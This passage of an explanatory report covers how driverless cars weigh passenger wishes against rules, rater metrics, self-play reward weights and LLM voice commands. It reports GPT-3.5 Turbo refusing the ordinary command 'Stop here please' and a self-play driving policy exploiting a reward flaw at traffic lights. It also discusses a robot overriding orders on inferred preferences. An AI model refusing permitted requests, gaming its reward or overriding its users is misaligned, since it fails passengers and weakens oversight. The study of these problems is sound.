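A hard constraint is a condition that a path must meet, however well it does on other counts. The system first discards every path that breaks the condition, then uses its cost function to choose among the rest. In the restroom example, a constraint against illegal stops would rule out the bus lane at any value of $u$. The choice between the petrol station and driving on would still depend on the passenger's urgency, with the same threshold of 0.28.

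The best-known published constraints for driving are those of Mobileye, a driving technology company, which calls them Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and bases its cars' driving policy on them. Arizona Commerce Authority's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* lists the model's five rules in plain words: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, give right of way instead of taking it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The car continually works out the worst that the vehicles around it could reasonably do and keeps enough room to cope.

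Someone still has to choose numbers for terms like "reasonable" and "enough room" before a computer can use them. Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility, of which Mobileye is a member, set out to find values for such safety measures in recordings of everyday American driving. These values limit how much a passenger's preferences can change the driving. If the model allows for very hard braking by the car ahead, the vehicle must keep a long gap, even when a passenger asks for a brisker ride.

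A planner with hard constraints has no options left when no path satisfies all of them. Suppose a car must not hit anything or cross a double solid line, and an obstacle appears too close for it to stop. Every available path breaks one of the two constraints. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, avoid this problem by not ruling out any outcome. Because the car has to do something, the specification should define which violation is the least bad.

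### Putting the rules in order

Censi and colleagues worked at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company that Aptiv owned. Their "rulebook" is a rule hierarchy, an ordered set of driving rules in which the car considers a lower rule only after satisfying the higher ones. Each rule is a function $r(x) \ge 0$ that measures how badly an outcome $x$ violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. For example, a rule for a 45 km/h speed limit could multiply the time the car spends above the limit by how far over the limit it goes. A car that has to break the limit for a more important purpose would then break it as little as possible.

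To compare two outcomes under a complete ranking, the system finds the highest rule on which they differ and picks the outcome with the smaller violation of that rule. Lower rules have no effect, however much the outcomes differ on them. In the case of the double line, "don't collide" ranks above "don't cross the line", so the car crosses the line to avoid a collision.

If legality ranks first in the restroom example, the car never chooses the bus lane, however urgent the need, because stopping at the petrol station and driving on both have a legality violation of zero and the bus lane does not. If every option were illegal, the car could still use the rulebook to choose one, whereas a hard constraint would exclude them all.

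However, ranking everything would also serve the passenger badly. Suppose the order is legality, then detour, then the wait for a restroom. The car always drives on, because driving on involves no detour and the waits are never compared. If the wait ranks above the detour, the car always goes to the petrol station, even for a passenger who would rather get home. Neither order uses $u$. Censi and colleagues let designers combine rules of equal rank into a single weighted sum. Legality can come first, with detour and waiting time added together below it. The passenger's urgency then counts fully in the choice between legal stops but cannot make the car choose an illegal stop over a legal one.

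A passenger can safely have a great deal of influence over a weight if the developer has already ranked that weight below everything it must not affect. An urgency slider is harmless in that position, but in the original sum, a passenger could set it high enough to outweigh the rule against stopping illegally.

Censi and colleagues say that national regulation, based on public debate, should ideally set the priorities between conflicting rules. Developers would then settle whatever the regulations left open, which could be a lot. For example, if an object is sticking out into the car's lane, a car that ranks lane-keeping above clearance will squeeze past within its lane. If clearance ranks higher, the car will cross the lane marking to leave more room. Passengers and cyclists might have strong feelings about this choice, but the developer makes it unless a regulator already has.

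Censi and colleagues suggest learning the minimum clearance from data on local driving, so that the car adapts to a city's habits while higher-priority safety rules stay fixed. In *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, Aptiv describes its foundational rules as "defined by our team" and offers them as a guide for regulators. Aptiv expects driving style to vary by manufacturer.

A passenger's wish could be added to a rulebook as a new rule. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the very bottom never reverses a preference the rulebook already had, while adding one anywhere else might. The bottom is therefore a safe place for "prefer the smoother route", but the rule may have very little effect there because it counts only when two paths tie on every rule above it. If one of those rules measures delay in seconds, exact ties will be rare, so a company could offer passengers a comfort setting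 that works as designed but almost never changes the ride.

### The case for exceptions

Strictly ranking the rules forbids some things that sensible drivers would do. If a rule against entering the oncoming lane ranked above leaving extra space, a car couldn't put one wheel over the line to give the vehicle beside it more room. Designers can write in exceptions, as nuTonomy did for the double line, but they won't anticipate every case that needs one.

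Helou and colleagues, most of whom worked at the driverless-car company Motional, tested a rulebook against the judgement of ordinary drivers. They made 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenes and asked 65 people to watch pairs of drives through the same scene and pick the more reasonable one. Each person had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. Experts had written the rulebook's 14 rules and ranked most of them without seeing these judgements.

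The rulebook matched the crowd's overall verdict on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare. It could not compare 118 of the 1,682 pairs, usually because the experts had left two rules unranked. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of rule violations fitted to the judgements, matched the verdict on 79.1%. A random forest, which is harder to interpret, reached 82.3%. The median annotator matched the verdict 84.1% of the time. For most scenes, then, it made little difference whether the system ranked the rules or added up their weighted violations.

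In unusual cases, both the rulebook and the learned models sometimes disagreed with the annotators. In one pair, a car either drove much too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked straying onto the wrong side as worse, but all 14 annotators who saw the pair disagreed. In another scene, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. The logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as the better option, against the view of 29 out of 34 annotators. The rulebook ranked it as worse because the experts had given the rule against hitting pedestrians the highest priority.

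The study covered only sunny weather on two simple maps, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Helou and colleagues also note that viewers cannot easily judge comfort or speed from a simulation, and concluded that their 14 rules needed additions for comfort and for crosswalks. The annotators watched from outside and had no journey to finish, so the results are weak evidence of what passengers want.

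Helou and colleagues suggest making the order less strict by ignoring breaches of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. This would fix the case of the car that strayed slightly over the line, but it works less well in the restroom example. Suppose the developer ignores stops in a bus lane that last under 30 seconds, and letting a passenger out takes 20. The stop then counts as legal, and its penalty is only $1+u$. That is lower than the penalty for the petrol station at every level of urgency, and lower than the penalty for driving on once $u$ passes about 0.04, so the car would use the bus lane for almost anyone who mentioned a restroom.

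The threshold removes the penalty for small breaches entirely, which is more than is needed to answer the objection. A developer could instead move short bus-lane stops into the lower tier and apply the original penalty of 10 there. The car would then make a short illegal stop when $u$ exceeded 1.2, but a longer one would stay forbidden whatever the value of $u$. The developer could also write the exception as a higher rule, for example by ranking a medical emergency above the ban on stopping. That would handle the serious cases without opening the bus lane to everyone, although the car would need some way to tell an emergency from an inconvenience.

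All these replies keep the order and make someone responsible for the exceptions. They take more work than a single penalty for illegal stops. Fourteen rules already produce 91 pairs to compare, and Helou and colleagues doubt that experts can rank a much larger set by hand.

### Learning from drivers and raters

A developer who doesn't want to choose the weights can try to infer them through inverse reinforcement learning, in which software searches for weights that would give recorded human driving a high score. Knox and colleagues note that people still usually choose the features, and there is no obvious way to check the result without already knowing the right objective. The data also reflect the drivers who were recorded. A recording may show that a driver pulled in at a petrol station but not that a child in the back needed a restroom, so the system can learn how people pull in without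 learning when a passenger would want it to.

Ratings let people judge driving that nobody would want to record on a real road. Waymo researchers published a large set of ratings in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They collected 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, that show rare situations such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. For a critical moment in each segment, a model generated up to 64 possible paths covering the next 5 seconds. Software reduced these to a small, varied set, from which trained raters selected three and scored them out of ten.

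Every path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient progress, such as hesitating. The score is another weighted sum, and on the basic scale an illegal manoeuvre loses as many points as needless braking and hesitation together. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults, which leaves part of the weighting to their judgement.

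A driving system earns marks by planning a path close to one that the raters marked highly. If a reference path has a rating of $s_{\text{rater}}$, a nearby path receives

$$s_{\text{rater}} \times 0.1^{\max\left\{\max\left\{\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\,\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right\}-1,\;0\right\}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are its distances from the reference, along the road and across it, and the two values of $\tau$ are the distances that the metric tolerates. At 40 km/h or more, a path can be 1 metre to the side after 3 seconds without losing anything. At 1.2 metres, a perfect 10 falls to about 6.3. The system receives the best score that any of the three references gives it, averaged over two moments, and never less than 4.

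The metric was first used to grade systems, but some teams now train on it, which makes the raters' marks the system's objective. Poutine used the raters' score as its reward and reached 7.99. AutoVLA, a similar type of system, used its distance from the recorded path as its reward and reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues consider the choice of reward the major reason for the difference, but the systems also had different training data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

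None of the five criteria measures whether the car did what its passenger wanted. Passengers benefit from the marks for smooth and efficient driving, but the raters decide how much of each is appropriate. The system's only instruction about the trip is to go straight, left or right at the next junction. A request for a restroom stop could reach the system as a right turn, but there is no command for stopping, hurrying or driving more gently. Xu and colleagues present the dataset as a research benchmark, so the 2-point and 1-point deductions are not evidence of the weights used in Waymo's taxis.

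### Weights that can change after training

In most of these methods, someone fixes the weights before the car drives. Apple's GigaFlow, the system behind *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, leaves them adjustable. It trains a driving policy (the network that turns what a car detects into actions) by self-play, in which copies of the policy share a simulated road and learn from their interactions. The policy drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in training, which used no recordings of human drivers.

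GigaFlow's reward is a weighted sum. Cars gain reward by reaching their goals and staying in lane, and lose it by colliding, running red lights or stop signs, or accelerating too sharply. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave each simulated driver random weights and fed them to the network as an input. The network learned to drive under all of them, so a user can change its driving style by changing those weights, without retraining. Some simulated drivers were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against traffic.

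This comes close to a control panel for a car's priorities, and it has the same problem as the restroom sum. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues lowered the weight on red lights, the policy became more likely to run them when that served its other goals. Locking that weight and letting passengers adjust only the weight on progress would not be enough to prevent this. A weighted sum depends on the ratios between its weights, so raising the weight on progress has much the same effect as lowering the one on red lights. The company would also need to limit the progress setting or add a rule that overrides the sum.

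GigaFlow's simulated cars also learned to visit intermediate waypoints on the way to their goals, so a restroom stop could be added as a waypoint without changing the weights.

The policy scored well on three standard tests of driving software, which set different priorities. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan does not penalise running red lights, but it penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so running a light can raise the score. Whoever writes a test therefore also chooses the weights, at least for developers who want to do well on it.

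The policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents with its weights set to put safety first. It drove only in simulation, among copies of itself, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they largely left out the problem of detecting what is on the road.

Later projects have kept the adjustable weights but have not always used them to offer a choice. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a system trained across a range of styles and then fixed at a single "careful-driver" setting for actual use. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) observes that with adjustable weights, designers have to choose the range of values used in training instead of a single set. A passenger could not count on good driving in a style outside that range.

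Self-play has also reproduced some of the errors that Knox and colleagues warned about. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a similar system on a map of a real city where they hope to deploy it. The weights produced the intended range of styles, but the system also exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. *CounterPlay* (2026) lists traffic violations and habits that don't fit in with human drivers among the known limits of self-play.

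Some researchers have responded by bringing human driving back into the objective. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that a policy that only maximises its reward may behave unpredictably around people, and adds a reward for driving as a model of human traffic would. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) combine self-play with a small amount of human driving data. Both approaches should make a car easier for others to predict, but they also pull it towards typical driving, which may not suit a passenger who wants something unusual.

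### What developers publish

Companies have published methods more readily than numbers. Mobileye has opened its safety model to outside scrutiny and invites people to find a situation it can't handle. nuTonomy published the mathematics of its rulebooks but kept its production rules private. Censi and colleagues say that their examples illustrate the approach and are not the precise specification used in the company's cars. Waymo has released its raters' criteria and many of their scores for research.

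These documents and Waymo's California filing don't include the figures needed to determine what a taxi in service would do in the restroom example. They also don't show whether any degree of urgency could change where the car stops.

Outsiders would need such figures to run the sanity checks on a commercial car, but the figures have been hard to get even from academic research. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described its reward and training conditions, and the researchers had to write to the teams behind the other nine. A published reward would not reveal every problem either. Sisask and colleagues wrote their own reward and still had to watch the trained system drive before they could trace what was wrong with it.

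## How a vehicle learns and follows one person's preferences

Someone still has to set a driving system's adjustable weights for the person in the car. The passenger can pick a preset mode, let the system study how they drive, choose between sample rides, or say what they want. The car has to do more with each successive method. With a preset, it only loads stored numbers, but with a remark such as "I'm late for work", it has to infer what the passenger wants it to do. Most of the research concerns driving style, so it is hard to apply to a passenger who needs a restroom.

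### Preset modes

Many cars offer modes such as "sport", "comfort" and "eco", and Tesla's driving profiles follow the same idea. In a driving system, a mode is a stored set of planner settings. In *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*, Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such sets for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and tested them in simulation.

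Apollo plans its speed by minimising a weighted sum:

$$J = w_s J_s + w_v J_v + w_a J_a + w_j J_j$$

The four terms penalise deviation from the planned position, deviation from the target speed, acceleration, and jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes. A similar sum governs sideways movement. Bi and colleagues simulated the same lane change hundreds of times with different weights and limits, with the car at 126 km/h and the traffic around it at 80 km/h. An algorithm sorted the 425 valid runs by features such as duration and sideways acceleration into three groups, which the researchers called aggressive, normal and conservative. They chose three levels of intensity from each group.

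On a simulated Austrian motorway, the settings produced clearly different lane changes. Five of the nine are shown here, with the weight that discourages abrupt sideways movement:

| Setting | Weight on sideways smoothness | Average lane-change time | Peak sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, level 1 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 3.5 m/s² |
| Aggressive, level 3 | 8,000 | 3.7 s | 3.4 m/s² |
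| Normal, level 1 | 12,000 | 3.8 s | 3.1 m/s² |
| Conservative, level 1 | 20,000 | 5.2 s | 2.8 m/s² |
| Conservative, level 3 | 60,000 | 6.2 s | 2.0 m/s² |

Bi and colleagues intended level 3 to be the strongest version of each style, but aggressive level 3 changed lanes more slowly than aggressive level 1, so a passenger who turned the setting up would get a calmer ride. The cause may be the ranking score, which measures how far a run is from the average lane change but not in which direction.

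These simulations had no passengers, so we don't know whether people would find the conservative settings comfortable. Presets also bundle choices, so someone who likes quick lane changes but gentle braking may find no mode that offers both.

### Learning from a person's own driving

A developer can apply inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of one person's driving instead of offering modes. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* that this takes a lot of data for each user and that the computing work grows with the number of users. The method also can't help a taxi passenger who has never driven.

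A more basic problem is that people may not want a car that drives as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* They recorded participants driving in a simulator and later had them ride in a simulated autonomous car that used several driving styles, including an aggressive one, a defensive one, the participant's own and another participant's. Participants did not know which style was theirs.

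Participants in a driving simulator study tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own, and to mistake the style they preferred for their own. Their preferences also varied with the traffic situation. A simulator can't reproduce the danger of a real road, but the result is a problem for any system that infers what people want as passengers from how they drive. Asking them directly would not entirely solve it, since someone who asks a car to "drive like me" may have in mind a calmer style than their own.

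### Choosing between two rides

Passengers can compare rides without demonstrating a style or finding words for it. The system shows two possible trajectories, the passenger picks one, and the system updates its estimate of the weights. The standard model, usually called the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that someone prefers ride $A$ to ride $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[R(A)-R(B)]}}$$

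Here $R$ is the ride's reward, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better ride. At $\beta = 0$ the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows, mistakes become rare.

In the earlier choice between a café and a library, let $u$ again stand for urgency. The café (3 minutes away, 8 minutes of detour) has a penalty of $8+3u$, and the library (10 minutes away, 1 minute of detour) has a penalty of $1+10u$. Suppose the car assigns equal probability to a patient passenger with $u=0.5$, for whom the library is better by 3.5, and an urgent one with $u=2$, for whom the café is better by 7.

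With $\beta = 0.2$, the patient passenger would choose the café 33% of the time and the urgent one 80% of the time. If the passenger chooses the café, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(u=2 \mid \text{café}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.33} \approx 0.71$$

A second choice of the café would raise this to about 0.85. With $\beta = 1$, a single choice would have raised it to 0.97. If a developer sets $\beta$ too high, the car will therefore treat a careless tap on a screen as strong evidence of what the passenger prefers.

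Some comparisons are also more informative than others. If the car had offered a choice between the petrol station and driving on, as in the earlier cost example, choosing the station would have raised the probability of $u=2$ to only 0.59, because both kinds of passenger would probably choose it. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used software to select the pairs that would narrow down the possible weights fastest, and tested the method on simulated driving.

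Asking a passenger to compare hypothetical rides is a good way to learn lasting preferences, such as how sharply a car should brake, but a need for a restroom lasts only minutes. If the car kept $u=2$ for the next morning's commute, it would put far too much weight on being near a toilet. Someone in real discomfort also won't want to answer a series of such questions.

### From a remark to a driving style

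Passengers can use speech to express a need as it arises. Bi and colleagues connected their Apollo settings to a language model, which reads a command and labels it aggressive, normal or conservative. The car then loads the matching settings. To help the model interpret indirect remarks, the system retrieves the three most similar examples from a stored collection and adds them to the prompt.

Bi and colleagues tested seven language models on sets of 80 commands. With the stored examples, average accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.0% for commands that named a style explicitly, and from 71.8% to 82.0% for indirect remarks.

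No label in this scheme is correct for "I need a bathroom." A model might reasonably choose "aggressive" because the passenger is in a hurry, or "conservative" because the passenger is uncomfortable. Either label would only affect how the car changes lanes, and the car would still drive to the original destination instead of a bathroom.

### Combining habits with an instruction

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, let a remark adjust a person's usual driving style. Their system is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and text and puts out driving actions. Thirty drivers filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, then drove twenty scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The system uses this material in four steps:

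1. One network turns a driver's questionnaire into a list of numbers, called a user embedding. Another does the same with stretches of recorded driving. Training brings the lists closer together when they belong to the same driver and pushes them apart when they don't, so that the questionnaire alone eventually gives an estimate of how someone drives.
2. The driving model receives the embedding along with the camera image, the route and any instruction. It makes an ordinary plan and then adds a personal correction to the speed and steering.
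3. During training, the model earns a reward for actions that resemble the driver's own.
4. To teach it to follow instructions, the researchers use a different reward, $R = w_s R_{\text{safety}} + w_e R_{\text{efficiency}} + w_c R_{\text{comfort}}$. For each instruction and traffic scene, a large language model proposes the weights, a preferred speed, comfort limits and a minimum time to collision. Human experts review the proposals.

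A remark such as "I'm late for work" corresponds to an aggressive style, which raises the weight on efficiency and the preferred speed and lowers the minimum time to collision. The trained network uses both the remark and the driver's profile, so a cautious driver who is late still gets a more cautious ride than a bold driver who is late. When the road is blocked, a vehicle using the aggressive style overtakes at once, while one using the conservative style waits until the oncoming lane is clear.

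Wang and colleagues tested Drive My Way in closed-loop simulation, where each action affects what happens next. They compared it with SimLingo, the driving model it builds on, and with a version of StyleDrive, which uses three fixed styles. Drive My Way's efficiency score was 18.8% higher under aggressive instructions than under conservative ones. The difference was 3.7% for SimLingo and 6.0% for StyleDrive.

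This responsiveness lowered the success rate under aggressive instructions. Drive My Way successfully completed 67.4% of routes under those instructions and 71.6% under conservative ones. A version with fixed reward weights completed about 71% under every style, but its driving barely changed from one style to another. The late passenger might not have arrived any sooner with Drive My Way, either. Average travel time under aggressive instructions was 26.9 seconds for Drive My Way, 25.4 for SimLingo and 19.7 for the fixed-weight version. The researchers ended each run at the first collision, which may distort these times.

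In the study of long-term habits, ten evaluators compared the system's driving with recordings of the driver it was imitating and rated the similarity out of ten. It scored 8.7 and 8.3 for two drivers from its training data, and 7.8 and 8.0 for two who were not in that data. A system that used only a preference for speed or comfort scored between 3.5 and 6.2. In a separate study, five evaluators watched clips of the car following instructions and rated Drive My Way above SimLingo and StyleDrive for every style and type of scene.

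These ratings are good evidence that the system can imitate a driver and respond to a remark, but not that the drivers would enjoy the ride, which Basu and colleagues' result gives reason to doubt. The instructions also affect a safety margin, because the aggressive setting allows shorter times to collision. A developer could put that margin in a higher tier of a rule hierarchy, so that a passenger's remark could change the speed but not the margin.

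### Passenger instructions on recorded drives

In *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer tested free-form instructions on recordings of real traffic. The instructions came from doScenes, a set that annotators wrote for short clips filmed in Boston and Singapore. For each clip, the annotators imagined being in a taxi and wrote what they would have said to get the driver to do what the driver actually did.

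The researchers gave these instructions to OpenEMMA, an open-source driving model. OpenEMMA describes the scene, picks out important road users, estimates what the car intends to do and then predicts a path of ten steps. They added the passenger's words to the scene-description prompt and told the model to give them priority unless that would be unsafe. They then measured how far each predicted path was, on average, from the one the human driver had taken:

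$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t\rVert$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$ and $y_t$ is the recorded one. Across 849 scenes, instructions cut the average error by 98.7%, from 6,201 to 79. Nearly all of that gain came from a small number of scenes in which the model had placed the car implausibly far away. In many of these, the car should have stayed still, and an instruction to wait for the light helped it do so.

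After the researchers removed about twenty outliers, the average error was 2.879 without instructions and 2.929 with them, so a typical instruction made the prediction slightly worse. The best-worded instruction for each scene reduced the error by 5.1%, to 2.732, and the worst raised it by 8%, to 3.11. Finding the best wording required comparing the results with what the driver had done, which a passenger can't do in advance.

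Instructions of four words or fewer did worst, increasing the error from 3.001 to 3.323, while instructions of 9 to 12 words reduced it slightly. This is a problem for urgent requests, because people in distress tend to say things like "stop here".

The test is also weak evidence of how well the model would obey a real passenger. The annotators wrote their instructions with hindsight, and no car drove the paths the model planned. A path could follow the instruction and still score badly because the human driver took a different one. Processing took about 20 minutes per clip.

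### Trials in real cars

*LLM4AD* (2024) presents Talk2Drive as the first use of a large language model in a real autonomous vehicle. Researchers fitted it to a Lexus and tested it with seven drivers on a proving ground and in a stadium car park in Indiana. A human always sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over.

Speech recognition turns the passenger's command into text, which the car sends to GPT-4 over a mobile connection, along with the speed limit, weather and traffic. GPT-4 writes a short program that changes settings such as the target speed. Before running the program, the system checks that the code has a valid format and that the action is feasible. For instance, it would reject a move to the left if the car were already in the leftmost lane. After the trip, the system stores the passenger's feedback in a memory that the model uses next time.

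An example entry in *LLM4AD* records a passenger who said "I'm on my way to the urgent care" and afterwards rated the ride "A little bit too fast". The model reasonably inferred that someone going to a clinic wants to hurry, but this passenger wanted to go slower than those words suggested. The system learned this only through the feedback it requested after the ride.

Cui and colleagues later built a smaller model that runs on the car's own computer. It adjusts how the controllers correct speed and steering, and responds in under 2 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for GPT-4o. Seven people aged 23 to 30 tested it on a track as the car accelerated, changed lanes and turned. For each instruction, they rode once with the new system and once with default settings, without knowing which was which.

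For direct instructions, people took over on 5.6% of trips with the new system and 19.4% with the default. For the most indirect instructions, the rates were 8.3% and 36.1%. These last rates would fit 3 and 13 takeovers in 36 trips, so the improvement looks large but is based on few takeovers. The default system also did not use the instructions, so it was easy to beat.

In a test with three people, removing the memory raised the takeover rate from 6.7% to 24.4%. Memory can also mislead a model. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (2026) reports that a language-model driver with one set of eight remembered driving episodes was so aggressive that it crashed in every hazard. Replacing that set made it so timid that it ran out of time in all of them. Those memories were about how to drive, not a passenger's tastes, but a personal memory would also start with only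 a few trips.

Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, examined how Talk2Drive's code could fail. They ran it on a laptop, without a car, and spoke 30 commands to each of four language models. When a speaker said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist with the request, while the other three models chose to stop. In the Claude Opus 4.5 run, the speech software detected nothing when someone asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane, and the model ordered a lane change to the left.

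Responses were also slow. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds on average to respond, during which a car at 60 mph covers more than 80 metres. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds, long enough to travel about 1.7 miles at that speed. Feakins and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, and 30 commands are too few to estimate how often they would.

*LLM4AD* draws a similar conclusion from its own simulations, in which even the best language-model driver had some collisions. It recommends leaving immediate control of the car to a separate, faster system and using language models for slower tasks, such as interpreting preferences. Waymo goes further and doesn't let its voice assistant adjust the driving style.

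### What people say and what they want

A car can recognise every word of "I need a bathroom" and still respond badly, for instance by pulling over at the nearest kerb. The passenger has given only the reason for a request, so the car has to find a bathroom that is open, estimate how long the passenger can wait, and probably provide a ride afterwards.

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the more general question of when a machine should follow orders. In its model, a person who knows their own preferences repeatedly gives a robot orders, but some of the orders don't serve those preferences. The robot can carry out each order literally, or use all the orders so far to infer the person's preferences and act on those. Obedience is the best policy if the person never makes mistakes, but Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that infers preferences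 can do better than an obedient one if the person is imperfect.

For example, suppose a patient passenger with $u=0.5$ makes the same trip to the library every day, but sometimes asks for the café by mistake. At $\beta = 0.2$ this happens on a third of trips, and each mistake leaves the passenger 3.5 minutes worse off by their own standards. If the car takes every request literally, the passenger loses an average of about 1.2 minutes per trip. After enough trips, a car that learns can recognise the pattern and suggest the library, or go there without asking.

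This depends on the car having the right model of the passenger. Suppose the passenger uses a wheelchair and asks for the café because its toilet has no steps. A car that considers only travel time will attribute these requests to urgency. One day it finds a toilet that is a minute closer but up a flight of stairs, and takes the passenger there instead. The obedient car would have gone to the café, where the passenger could use the toilet.

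Milli and colleagues found that a robot's performance can suffer in this way when its model leaves out something the person cares about or is wrong about how reliable the person's orders are. They suggest that robots should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience, and they examine ways for a robot to detect that its model is wrong. A taxi that errs on the side of obedience could propose the closer toilet and go there only if the passenger agrees.

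### "Stop now" on a freeway

Suppose a passenger says "stop now" while the car is in the middle lane of a freeway, 4 minutes from the next exit. Taken literally, the order means stopping in the lane, which almost nobody would want. If the passenger needs a restroom, the car should take the exit and find one. But if the passenger has chest pain or has noticed smoke, 4 minutes could be far too long.

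The car can weigh these possibilities without being certain. Let $p$ be the probability of a real emergency, $E$ the harm of waiting for the exit in that emergency, and $S$ the added danger of stopping on the shoulder. The shoulder is the better choice when $pE > S$. If $E$ is 50 times $S$, the car should use the shoulder whenever $p$ is above 2%. So stopping on the shoulder might be right even when the passenger probably needs a restroom. The car could avoid an unnecessary stop by asking a quick question, such as "Are you in danger?", if it doesn't wait long for an answer.

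Milli and colleagues' argument supports inference over literal obedience in cases like this, but these are also the cases in which a wrong model does most damage. If the developer has trained the car to treat "stop now" as expressing only impatience or discomfort, then $p$ is zero. Repeating or shouting the order will not change this, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. A car that pulled onto the shoulder whenever a passenger said "stop" would serve this passenger better.

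The car also can't rely on how the passenger drives to decide where to stop. Someone who has pulled onto the shoulder when driving may not want to be driven there as a passenger, if Basu and colleagues' finding extends to stopping. The car would do better to keep a fixed rule against stopping in a lane of moving traffic when it can reach somewhere safer, and use what it has learned about the passenger to choose among the remaining places.

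## When the passenger and the operator want different things

Even a car that perfectly identifies what a passenger wants may not do it, because the operator may have a rule against it. Most of the disputes reporters have covered involve Waymo, whose riders have wanted to escape an attacker, reach a hotel, sleep, or get out of a freeway construction zone. Riders in trouble tend to call the company, so the outcome depends partly on what its remote staff can do.

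### What remote staff can do

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the driving system can contact a remote assistant when it meets something ambiguous, and the two communicate mainly through questions and answers. At a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones, for example, the question might be which lane the cones close. The assistant can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D picture of what the car has detected. They can then mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. In one of Waymo's videos, the car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into it.

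Seven companies described their remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared Aurora's staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight throughout. It also said that its driving system resolves the vast majority of the questions it sends to remote staff before they reply.

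This works well when a car can't determine how to handle traffic cones, but it helps much less when a passenger wants something the driving system hasn't requested input on.

Waymo's incident team has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder, but it wouldn't help such a passenger either. It moves the car forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, and Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.

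Tesla gives its staff wider powers. Its letter lists commands for nudging a car forwards or backwards, locking and unlocking the doors, rebooting systems, and changing the destination or waypoints. As a last resort, staff can drive the car at up to 10 mph. They could therefore send a car to a restroom, though Tesla doesn't say whether they may do this simply because a passenger asks.

Executives from both companies had already answered questions on 4 February at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told senators that remote staff "provide guidance". *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (Tangermann, 2026) also quotes Tesla's Lars Moravy, who said that the controls for going, stopping and steering "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". Seven weeks later, Tesla's letter described staff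 using those controls remotely at low speed. Moravy was talking about security, so he may have meant only that hackers couldn't take control.

Remote advice can also make a car's driving worse. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, counters the companies' assurances with an incident in which a Waymo relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Presumably the driving system can reject only suggestions it recognises as unsafe.

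Some situations require someone at the scene to take control of the car. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer got in and drove it out of the way, as Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reports. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), he got in after about 30 seconds, then needed nearly a minute, in contact with Waymo, to disengage the driving system and drive into a nearby parking garage. Passengers can't do this because Waymo's software doesn't let them take over from the driver's seat.

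### An attacker in front of the car

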